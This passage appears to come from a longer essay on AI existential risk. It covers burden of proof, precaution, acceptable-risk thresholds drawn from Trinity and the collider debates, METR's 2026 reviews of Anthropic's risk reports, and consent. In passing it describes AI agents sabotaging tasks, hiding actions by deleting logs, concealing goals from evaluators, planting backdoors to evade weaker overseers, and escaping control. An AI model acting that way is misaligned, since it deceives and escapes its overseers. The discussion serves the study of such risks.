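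Cegłowski thought that the case for AI risk fails on both the inside and the outside view. On the inside view, he argued that intelligence brings less power than people assume, since even Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. On the outside view, he saw a religion for programmers, with an all-powerful being, several routes to immortality and an urgent need for money. He also cited the writer Scott Alexander, who as a young man read several crackpot histories of the world, believed each one until he read the rebuttal, and concluded that he couldn't trust his own feeling of being convinced. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended Cegłowski's talk again in June 2026.

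The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies long-term risks from AI, answered him in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. It accepted that strange appearances are evidence against a claim, but thought that they matter much less once we have heard the arguments. MIRI objected that judging a claim by how strange it looks works just as well against unusual beliefs that are true. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. The same reasoning would have led people to dismiss the crop scientist Norman Borlaug if he had predicted that he would save a billion lives.

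MIRI adds that an argument is useful if it is more likely to persuade when its conclusion is true. This suggests a way to combine the two views. Suppose that, before hearing any arguments, you give a new technology a one-in-1,000 chance of being able to destroy humanity. You then hear an argument that would be 20 times as likely to convince you if the danger were real. Your credence should rise to about 2%. But if you are as persuadable as the young Alexander, and a good speaker could convince you of a false claim half as often as a true one, your credence should rise only to about 0.2%.

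People who cannot judge the arguments for a risk have good reason to stay close to their initial view. AI researchers are better placed to do so, because they can check many of the steps and test some by experiment. In 2016, Cegłowski called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology", and doubted that a program on a server could do much without persuading people to help. MIRI replied that an internet connection is enough to hire workers, rent computers and copy code. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents can do real damage through such a connection, though people stopped them.

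Cegłowski's distrust of long chains of reasoning is harder to answer. Even if each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, the chain has only a 35% chance. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure of doom, but 35% is still very high when the conclusion is that humanity may die out. If each step had only a 50% chance, the chain would still have about a one-in-1,000 chance. The risk would become negligible only with many more steps or much weaker ones.

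Other objections don't dispute the chain itself. Torben Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as biased algorithms and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extinction. They also note that California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Even if warnings about extinction did distract from present harms, they could still be true.

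Another objection is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, short-sighted or malicious, so we should work on those failings rather than on scenarios of AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every bad decision counts as a human failing, the claim is trivial. Preventing the relevant failings may also require studying the worst scenarios.

The third objection is that humanity will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent and all-powerful computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues doubt that anyone could stop a superintelligence once it existed, since it could copy itself, manipulate people and prepare for attempts to shut it down. Here they assume the kind of power that Cegłowski denies. Their argument is stronger for the period before a superintelligence exists, when developers may not recognise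 a dangerous system and competition discourages them from stopping. It would be strange for a researcher to take comfort in the objection, since it relies on people refusing to build dangerous systems, and some of those people must be AI researchers.

### Who gains from being believed

Swoboda and colleagues report that Gebru regards talk of existential risk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI. But a company that tells the public its products might kill everyone invites regulation, and the tobacco and energy industries usually played down their risks. In 2024, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from warning regulators about safety. If the complaint was accurate, the company did not want every warning to get out. A lab may still benefit from vague talk of distant dangers while it hides specific problems, so neither its warnings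 nor its reassurances deserve much weight without evidence.

People outside the labs have interests too. Cegłowski argued that believers in AI risk gain status among themselves by holding outlandish ideas, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high estimate of doom has become a way to show commitment. MIRI had an obvious stake in its dispute with Cegłowski. One of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. Critics can win attention and readers by mocking the fear of extinction, as others can by spreading it. Coxon gave up equity, which suggests sincerity but doesn't show that Coxon is right.

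Researchers have a strong interest in believing that their own work is harmless. Bengio observes that when the risks are uncertain, developers can easily persuade themselves that they will solve the safety problem in time. Ord and colleagues describe a similar bias in risk assessment, where advocates of a project hope to find that it is safe and protesters hope to find that it is dangerous.

Suppose a project has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Its researchers would conclude that it is safe 90% of the time if it is safe, and 60% of the time if it is dangerous. When they announce that it is safe, the chance of danger falls only to about 7%. If an outside reviewer who would clear 90% of safe projects but only 10% of dangerous ones reached the same conclusion, the chance would fall to about 1%. The researchers may be honest and know far more than the reviewer, but their conclusion is weaker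 evidence because they would probably have reached it even if the project were dangerous.

The interests of the person making a risk claim matter less when others can inspect the evidence. A biased person can find a real flaw in a proof, and anyone can check whether the flaw is there. Interests matter most when someone asks to be trusted because of private knowledge or intuition. Labs often ask for this kind of trust, and everyone who forecasts extinction must ask for it to some extent.

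### Deciding without a precise number

A doctoral researcher whose advice appears in Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests setting decision thresholds before estimating the risk, because the estimate matters only for particular decisions. This can make disagreement about the risk much easier to handle. Suppose credible estimates of the risk from a new system range from 0.1% to 20%. For the slightly better chatbot, every estimate is far above the break-even probability of one in ten million, so nobody needs to know which is right. For the system that would save 80 million lives, the break-even probability is about 1%, so the decision depends on which estimate we accept.

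The same approach works for precautions. Suppose that delaying a powerful system by a month would remove a tenth of its risk of killing everyone. By Barnett's count, about 5 million people would die because of the delay, so it is worthwhile if the original risk is above roughly 0.65%. A researcher who is 90% confident in the sceptic and 10% confident in the person who says 10% puts the risk at 1%, and should therefore support the delay while still thinking that the sceptic is probably right.

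## Who must show that the work is safe, and how surely

A researcher can support a month's delay without settling on a probability, but a lab that releases a powerful system has to judge that the evidence of its safety is good enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that such a judgement is never purely scientific. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer can accept a batch of belt buckles after checking a few, but a drug company should check much more carefully before accepting that a medicine contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient.

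### Inductive risk

Philosophers use "inductive risk" to mean the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. If wrongly accepting "this is safe" is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, then by the break-even formula researchers need about 99.9% confidence to accept it. If it is a million times as bad, they need 99.9999%.

Such confidence requires a lot of testing. If an AI agent sabotages its task in 1% of runs, a team that watches 300 runs still has about a 5% chance of seeing no sabotage, so 300 clean runs only support the claim that the rate is below about 1%. To support a limit of one in a million, the team would need about 3 million clean runs, and even those would be weak evidence about situations unlike the ones it tested.

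Some critics reply that scientists should just report the probability and let others decide whether it is low enough. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends value-neutral risk assessment and objects that the argument from inductive risk depends on null hypothesis testing, a poor model of scientific reasoning in MacGillivray's view, in which a scientist either rejects a default hypothesis or does not. Rudner answered that anyone who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct.

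The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a more practical answer, based on studies of whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours, because many of the slides were borderline. A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth a tumour will make dioxin look more dangerous than one who calls none of them tumours. Pathologists have to make these choices before anyone can report a probability that dioxin causes cancer.

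The same thing happens when an evaluator reads the record of an AI agent that deleted a log file. The agent may have been hiding what it did or tidying up. If evaluators treat every such case as tidying, the lab's final estimate will be low, and anyone who sees only the estimate won't know why. Evaluators cannot avoid these judgements, but they can publish how they made them and let someone else decide how much risk is acceptable. Heather Douglas later wrote, in a passage quoted in *Inductive Risk*, that scientists should weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

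### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to do this in public policy. It is a family of rules under which serious possible harm justifies protective action before anyone has proved the harm. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, contrasts this with the stronger Wingspread Declaration of the late 1990s, which says that people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that those who propose an activity must bear the burden of proof.

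The weak version only rules out one excuse for not taking precautions. A lab could accept it and still conclude that no available precaution is worthwhile. The strong version is much closer to premise 3, that developers must show the risk is acceptable.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. It forbids building advanced AI, which might cause a catastrophe, but it also forbids not building it, because without advanced AI humanity might fail to develop a vaccine in time for the next pandemic. Sunstein suspects that people overlook this because they notice the losses a new technology might cause more readily than the benefits they would miss without it. Many also assume that natural things are safer, though some, such as tobacco, are harmful.

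The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 by limiting the principle to cases that meet three conditions, taken from John Rawls: decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner also excluded unrealistic outcomes, which rules out Pascal's mugger. A slightly better chatbot that carried a realistic risk of extinction would meet all three conditions. A system that might cure ageing would probably fail the second, at least for people who are dying, because they care a great deal about what they could gain.

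Daniel Steel's reply, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), applies more widely. He requires precautions to be consistent: the standard of harm and evidence that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. If several precautions pass, we should choose the one with the smallest drawbacks. Suppose a plausible route to catastrophe is enough to justify action. A month of extra testing passes easily, since it is hard to think of an equally plausible way for a month's delay to end civilisation. A permanent worldwide ban is harder to justify, because it could push development into secret military programmes or leave people without a defence against other dangers. Sunstein's objection therefore succeeds against a careless version of the principle but does not show that every precaution defeats itself.

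Ethics Unwrapped doubts that the precautionary principle can help with AI, partly because experts disagree so much that it is unclear whether there is enough evidence to trigger it. This is a serious problem for a ban, but less so for a safeguard that is easy to adopt, which needs less evidence to justify it. Neither Gardiner nor Steel gives a numerical threshold, so a developer who accepts the burden of proof still needs to know how small the risk must be, a question physicists have faced more than once.

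### Trinity and the three-in-a-million limit

Rudner wanted to know how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had insisted on being that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. The usual answer is that they would accept a risk of three in a million, but the evidence for that figure is poor.

*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) traces the worry to a 1942 meeting in Berkeley. Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air and fuse more nuclei. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low. J. Robert Oppenheimer nevertheless travelled to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago and was an expert on how very hot gases cool.

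A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. In their 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues therefore compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. It fell as the temperature rose, but the loss always exceeded the gain, so the reaction would die out. The weak point was that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists had to estimate it from the size of the nuclei. Experimenters at Oak Ridge measured it in the early 1950s, without being told directly why anyone wanted the data, and found that fusion was even less likely than estimated.

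The three-in-a-million figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage, in which Compton would have abandoned the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in one million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. This is probably a mistake, since Nautilus also reports Buck's figure as three in a million.

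Neither figure is good evidence of the standard anyone applied in 1945. Buck was reporting a conversation many years after the events, and the 1946 calculation compares amounts of energy, which does not yield a probability. When a professor of radiation physics repeated Buck's figure in 1975, Bethe rejected it and wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Bethe (1946) had called the public's concern "very well taken" before setting out to answer it.

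Compton's remarks are also hard to reconcile with each other. He told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, which suggests he would accept no risk. A risk of three in a million to the 2.3 billion people then alive would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Compton recalled in his memoir that he and Oppenheimer had concluded further experiments were needed to confirm that the air would not ignite. If that was the standard, the test did not meet it, because the measurements came years later.

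The physicists seem to have relied on a strong theoretical argument and a comfortable margin, without agreeing on an acceptable probability of disaster. They were right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. But the people who assessed the danger were also building the bomb, and wartime secrecy ruled out public review. The 1946 report stayed secret until 1979.

### The colliders

The debate about particle colliders took place in public. In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, newspapers reported fears that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks. Some feared that a strangelet could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The laboratory's director asked four eminent physicists to investigate, but one of them, Wit Busza, also led an experiment at the collider.

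They argued mainly from theory that dangerous strangelets almost certainly could not exist or could not form in the collider. They also pointed out that fast particles called cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. This comparison is imperfect because the debris from a cosmic ray usually flies on at nearly the speed of light, while a collider smashes two beams together and can leave debris almost at rest, which would give it more time to do damage.

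Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, physicists associated with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, dealt with this by looking at collisions between cosmic rays in space, which can also leave slow debris. If these collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would collect in young stars and blow them up. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. The physicists concluded that the chance of a catastrophe was below one in 50 million, which they considered reassuring.

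The physicist Adrian Kent was not reassured. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes*, he multiplied the limit by the 6 billion people then alive and got up to 120 expected deaths. The most conservative limit in the Brookhaven review allowed up to 60,000. No laboratory would run an experiment that it expected to kill 120 bystanders. Kent calculated that, to be consistent with existing radiation policy, the risk would have to be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if future generations were given no weight.

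A defender of the collider can reply that one in 50 million was an upper limit, not an estimate. The real risk might have been zero, and the theoretical arguments suggested that it was. Kent acknowledged that the Brookhaven group did not rely on the limits alone, but he objected that several physicists, at first including that group, had treated the limits as sufficient. He was right, because people who call a limit reassuring should be willing to accept a risk that large. If the reassurance comes from theory instead, it depends on how likely the theory is to be wrong, and the model-uncertainty formula applies.

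The argument from nature had another gap. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so the Earth's survival proves less than it seems to. They used the age of the Earth instead. If cosmic accidents often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that such accidents happen less than about once in a billion years.

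CERN's 2008 safety report on the Large Hadron Collider was more thorough. Under some theories, the collider could create microscopic black holes, so physicists looked for objects dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough, and astronomers can see that old stars of both kinds still exist. The five physicists who wrote the report mostly worked at CERN, but a committee of outside scientists reviewed it. An American court dismissed a lawsuit over the collider for lack of jurisdiction, so no judge ruled on its safety.

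The outside reviewers were still physicists, and neither laboratory said in advance how much risk it would accept. These weaknesses matter less for the colliders because similar collisions had already occurred naturally in enormous numbers. AI developers have no comparable natural evidence to cite.

### Can AI labs produce a number?

In May 2025, Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate a figure like Compton's before they build superintelligence. He and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) named it the "Compton constant" and defined it as the probability that humanity loses control of such a system. Tegmark's estimate was about 90%. He told the *Guardian* that it was not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He hoped that if several companies published such calculations, this would create the political will for governments to agree on safety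 rules.

The MIT group's paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, studied how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. It measured strength with Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players, and considered a gap of 400 points. In chess, the stronger player would be expected to score about ten times as much as the weaker at this gap. In the paper's model of oversight, a gap of this size meant that oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate, but only about 10% of the time when the stronger AI tried to hide a malicious backdoor in code.

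These measurements are useful, but getting from them to a 90% chance of losing control requires assumptions about how large the gap would be, whether people would get a second chance, and whether a system would try to escape at all. If a company published its calculation, readers could at least see its assumptions, which they can't do if it only says how confident it is.

A risk estimate is also of little use unless somebody has decided how much risk is acceptable. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared two kinds of threshold. A risk threshold directly limits the probability and size of a harm, while a capability threshold limits what a model can do before extra safeguards are required. They found risk thresholds better in principle but harder to apply, because risk estimates are so unreliable. They therefore recommended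 that companies use risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds, then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They thought regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk.

Existing standards for acceptable risk differ widely. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, told 80,000 Hours that the world would probably agree that getting AI's benefits sooner is not worth even a 1% risk of destroying civilisation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive is far stricter about ordinary industry. As a rule, it does not tolerate a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year for a member of the public, or above one in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people. If we reduce the acceptable probability in proportion to the number of deaths, the second limit becomes about one in 800 billion a year for an accident that kills everyone.

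| Standard | Highest acceptable risk | Expected deaths if it applied to killing all 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes's expectation | Below 1% in total | 80 million |
| British limit for one person | 1 in 10,000 a year | 800,000 a year |
| Compton's figure, as Buck gave it | 3 in a million for one test | 24,000 |
| British limit for accidents, scaled up | 1 in 800 billion a year | 0.01 a year |
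| Kent's figure from radiation policy | 10⁻¹⁵ a year | 0.000008 a year |

The British limit for one person permits so many deaths because it was never meant for a danger that could kill everyone at once. The strictest limits come from activities whose benefits are modest compared with what advanced AI might bring. A legislature could therefore reasonably choose a limit in between. But even the most permissive standard in the table would rule out the 5% risk that the median AI researcher gave in the 2023 survey, if that figure is right and most of the risk is avoidable.

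Nobody could show that an AI system meets the strictest standards either, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument is much greater than one in 800 billion. A regulator who adopted such a limit would in effect ban the technology. That might be the right decision, but the regulator should make it openly.

### What outside reviewers found in 2026

In practice, frontier labs argue for safety mostly in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four further claims support the second of these, but each is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The four may not be independent, since a model that could conceal its goals during training might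 also conceal them during the final assessment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models, as of July 2026, low. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

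A lab whose safety case rests on its models' weak capabilities needs a different case before it makes them much stronger, which its capabilities researchers are working to do. Similarly, a zoo could open an exhibit this month because its young bear is too small to hurt anyone, but the bear's current size gives no assurance about next year. On Rudner's view, the evidence of safety would also have to improve as the bear grew, since a mistake would become more serious.

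The review was relatively lightweight. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments and did not alter any conclusion.

METR's other reviews in 2026 were also mixed. In its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible. Its confidence came partly from the weeks people had already spent using the model without a major incident. Such evidence is valuable, but a lab can get it only after the release it is supposed to justify.

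Anthropic had also argued that the same model posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) did not think the company's February report adequately supported this claim. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had set its threshold for automated AI research itself, revised it since its previous report, and made the first judgement about whether its models had reached it.

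A developer does not really bear the burden of proof if it may continue without evidence that its work is safe. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei argues more broadly that a company can do far more to raise the industry's standards while it remains at the frontier. That may be a good reason to continue despite the uncertainty, but it is not evidence that the models are safe.

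Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, thinks outsiders cannot yet verify much because companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. A model may also do well on an alignment test because training taught it to pass such tests. Cotra wants outside investigators to collect new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and check the evaluators.

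Companies have reasons to withhold evidence from the public, and some of them are good. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could publish its main conclusions freely. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that might speed up other AI developers. If faster AI development is dangerous, publishing everything could increase the risk that the assessment was meant to measure. But the public then has to trust METR's conclusions, much as it once had to trust the physicists at Los Alamos, though METR could at least describe what was missing.

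### Consent

Even if a lab proved that the risk was one in 10,000, it would still be imposing that risk on people who had not agreed to it. Doctors need a patient's informed consent before a dangerous operation, and at first glance AI companies should need it from everyone they endanger.

Häggström concludes that this will not work. If each of 8 billion people had a veto, one refusal would stop a project. He thinks technological progress would halt, since almost every large project affects somebody who dislikes it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, adds that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because it leaves individuals unable to opt out. Unlike a patient who refuses surgery, nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that other people have released.

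In *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), Hansson gave two further reasons. It is often impossible to identify exactly who a project will affect. An extinction risk affects everyone alive, but infants cannot consent and future generations cannot be asked. More importantly, consent in medicine usually means accepting or refusing a proposal that an expert has already drawn up. People affected by a large project should be able to influence it earlier, while there are still alternatives. By the time a lab asks whether it may release a trained model, the public has lost its chance to ask for a different kind of AI.

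Giving everyone a veto would also be unfair to people who need the technology, because a single healthy person could block a cure for millions who are dying. Dying of a disease is different from being killed by an AI system, but it is hard to see why only the healthy person's refusal should count.

Häggström asks for collective consent through democracy, which he thinks would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he wrote that we had none of this. He thinks AI companies need such consent even if everything goes well, because they expect to transform work and the rest of society.

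Collective consent is easier to defend for a new airport than for a risk to the whole world. A country's voters can authorise a danger to themselves, but even a unanimous American vote would leave out about 96% of the people exposed to a global one. An international agreement would come closer to collective consent, though many governments do not represent their citizens. A majority may also have different interests from the minority it outvotes. An elderly electorate might accept a risk that its grandchildren would refuse, because in Bostrom's models people who are old or ill have the most to gain from a fast launch, while a healthy child could lose a whole lifetime.

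Hansson has proposed a different test that doesn't require a vote on each risk. He considers it acceptable to expose someone to a risk as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly passes this test because, although drivers endanger each other, nearly everyone benefits from travel, and the law limits speed and requires insurance. Today's AI development would pass less easily, because a farmer with no internet connection bears the same risk of extinction as a lab's largest shareholder but can expect far less in return. Sharing the benefits would make the arrangement fairer, but it would not justify a risk too great for anyone to accept.

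These ideas are compatible. A legislature could set the highest acceptable risk before a lab trains its model, independent evaluators could judge whether the lab stays within that limit, and other countries could take part in both decisions. If publishing the evidence would be dangerous, officials with the power to refuse approval could examine it in private. Not everyone would have consented, but the people exposed to the risk would have some control over it, which they do not have when a company sets and applies its own limit.

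A single researcher cannot hold a worldwide vote, but approval covers only the risks that the people giving it know about. If a lab's leaders tell a legislature that the danger is negligible while many of the lab's staff privately put it at 10%, the legislature has not consented to a 10% risk, and the staff may be the only people who know it hasn't.

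## The duty to find out

Staff who privately put the danger at 10% have at least formed a view. Other researchers doubt the danger without having looked into it, and premise 3 implies that they should. The mathematician William Clifford made the classic argument for such a duty in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877).

Clifford describes a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old and not very well built, and people have suggested to him that it may be unseaworthy. He wonders whether to pay for an overhaul, but reminds himself that it has come home safely from many voyages and decides to trust in Providence. He watches it leave with a light heart and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner sincerely believed that the ship was sound, but "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him".

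Clifford thinks the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. That can't be quite right, since nobody would have died, but the owner would have run the same risk for the same bad reasons, and a passenger who found out later could justly be furious. He deserves any blame for not looking as soon as the ship leaves harbour. Likewise, a researcher who ignores a risk of extinction deserves any blame for that when they take the risk, whatever happens later.

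Someone might object that the owner was at fault for sending the ship, whatever he believed. Clifford accepts that even an owner who feels certain should have the ship examined before trusting other people's lives to it. But he adds that someone who already holds a strong belief, or wants to hold it, can't investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. The owner should therefore have had the ship surveyed while he was still worried.

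The duty also applies to people who raise the alarm. In Clifford's other example, agitators on an island accuse members of a religious group of stealing children, and an official inquiry finds the accused innocent. The agitators are sincere, but they could easily have found the evidence. A campaigner who hasn't read AI researchers' replies makes a similar mistake by accusing them of gambling with everyone's lives.

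### Whether ignorance is an excuse

Culpable ignorance is ignorance for which a person is to blame because reasonable inquiry would have removed it. Suppose a doctor stops reading medical journals and later harms a patient with a treatment that the journals had warned against. Smith (1983), in *Culpable Ignorance*, asked whether such a person is to blame for the harm as well as for the earlier failure to learn. Philosophers disagree about whether the ignorance is no excuse for the harm, a partial excuse or a full one. Smith concluded that only moral luck, the idea that blame can depend on things outside our control, could support the two stricter answers, and later decided that even moral luck does not fully support them. Miller (2018), in *Circumstantial ignorance and mitigated blameworthiness*, defends the partial excuse, because someone who harms a patient unknowingly may show less ill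 will than someone who does it knowingly. On all three answers, the doctor is to blame for not reading the journals.

The philosophers Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman think that even this blame is often unjustified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out their argument, which we can apply to a researcher who publishes a dangerous method without knowing of the danger:

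1. The researcher is to blame for publishing only if they are to blame for their ignorance.
2. People cannot choose their beliefs at will, so the researcher is to blame for the ignorance only if it came from an earlier blameworthy act, such as skipping a safety seminar.
3. The researcher is to blame for skipping the seminar only if they knew that skipping it was wrong, or were to blame for not knowing.

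The third step leads back to the first, so we have to keep looking further into the past for a moment when the researcher knowingly did wrong. If there was no such moment, the researcher is blameless. Most people who do harm through ignorance probably never had such a moment, so the argument would excuse them. It still has defenders, and Zimmerman developed it at length in the 2022 book *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility*, as Robichaud (2025) notes in a review.

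Critics reply that a person can be to blame without knowingly doing wrong. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, describes a dogsitter who keeps rolling a heavy wheelbarrow over a sleeping dog's tail because another route is slightly longer. He has read Descartes and believes that animals cannot feel pain. Magazines on his coffee table explain in detail why this is false. He has thought about checking but never bothers. Guerrero thinks the dogsitter is clearly to blame for his ignorance. He also points out that someone who goes ahead with an act while unsure whether it is wrong is taking a chance, which can be blameworthy even if the uncertainty is nobody's fault.

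FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, discusses Mr. Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Potter thinks his methods are fair and dismisses anyone who disagrees as naive. He never knowingly neglects a duty to reflect, but FitzPatrick still blames him, because he could reasonably have been expected to do better and failed through faults such as arrogance and incuriosity. The philosopher Neil Levy objects that Potter has no reason, from his own point of view, to correct a fault he does not recognise. FitzPatrick replies that Potter knows how to examine a claim, since he would never base his market forecasts on one group of analysts with a stake in the answer.

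This answer is especially strong against AI researchers, because their training is largely about how people fool themselves with data. A researcher who would reject a paper for testing its method on three hand-picked examples already knows why a joke on social media is a bad reason to dismiss the risk of catastrophe.

Even if Rosen and Zimmerman are right about when people are to blame for what they did, their argument doesn't settle what anyone should do now. Rosen accepts that people have what he calls procedural epistemic obligations, or duties to take steps to inform themselves. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, gives the example of checking that nobody is standing behind your car before you reverse. A driver who was never taught to look might be blameless for hitting a child, but should still have looked. Researchers also can't plan to use ignorance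 as an excuse, because someone who avoids reading about a risk so as not to be responsible for it already suspects that there is something to learn.

### Negligence and recklessness

The law distinguishes between ignoring a risk and failing to notice it. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal law, a person who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" is reckless, and a person who is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it is negligent. Both require conduct that falls grossly short of what is expected of a law-abiding or reasonable person in the same situation.

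Taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is "unjustifiable" as well as "substantial". The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* notes that someone with a proper purpose, such as a surgeon, can create even a substantial risk without being reckless. So a researcher who works on AI while believing it might be dangerous is reckless only if they lack a good enough reason.

These definitions give an odd result for the shipowner. He knew about the risk when he decided against an overhaul, which looks like recklessness. By the time the ship sailed, he had talked himself out of his doubts, which looks more like negligence, the lesser fault. He should not be able to lessen his blame by deceiving himself, so it makes sense to judge him by what he knew when he decided against the overhaul.

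Suppose an engineer takes the danger seriously, puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, and keeps training more autonomous agents with no extra precautions. A colleague who has heard the same warnings dismisses them and does the same work. The engineer may be reckless, while the colleague seems at worst negligent. But if the colleague stopped listening when the warnings began to sound plausible, the two are much closer in culpability than they appear. Someone who studied the evidence carefully and reasonably concluded that the risk was acceptable would be neither reckless nor negligent, even if a catastrophe followed.

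The legal categories are only an aid here. The Code sets no numerical threshold for a substantial risk, and conduct can be morally careless without being criminal.

### What researchers know about the argument

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about how well they knew the ideas behind the warnings. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% took part. Roughly two-thirds of the participants were academics and a sixth worked in industry.

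About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim, central to the basic case, that nearly any goal would lead a machine to gather resources and resist interference. Only 21% knew the term at least fairly well. The figures were similar for "scalable oversight", ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A third had at most heard of the AI alignment problem.

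These results partly reflect unfamiliar jargon. Some 43% of the participants were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory, though many probably use it every day without knowing its name. Similarly, 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, so some accepted a version of instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

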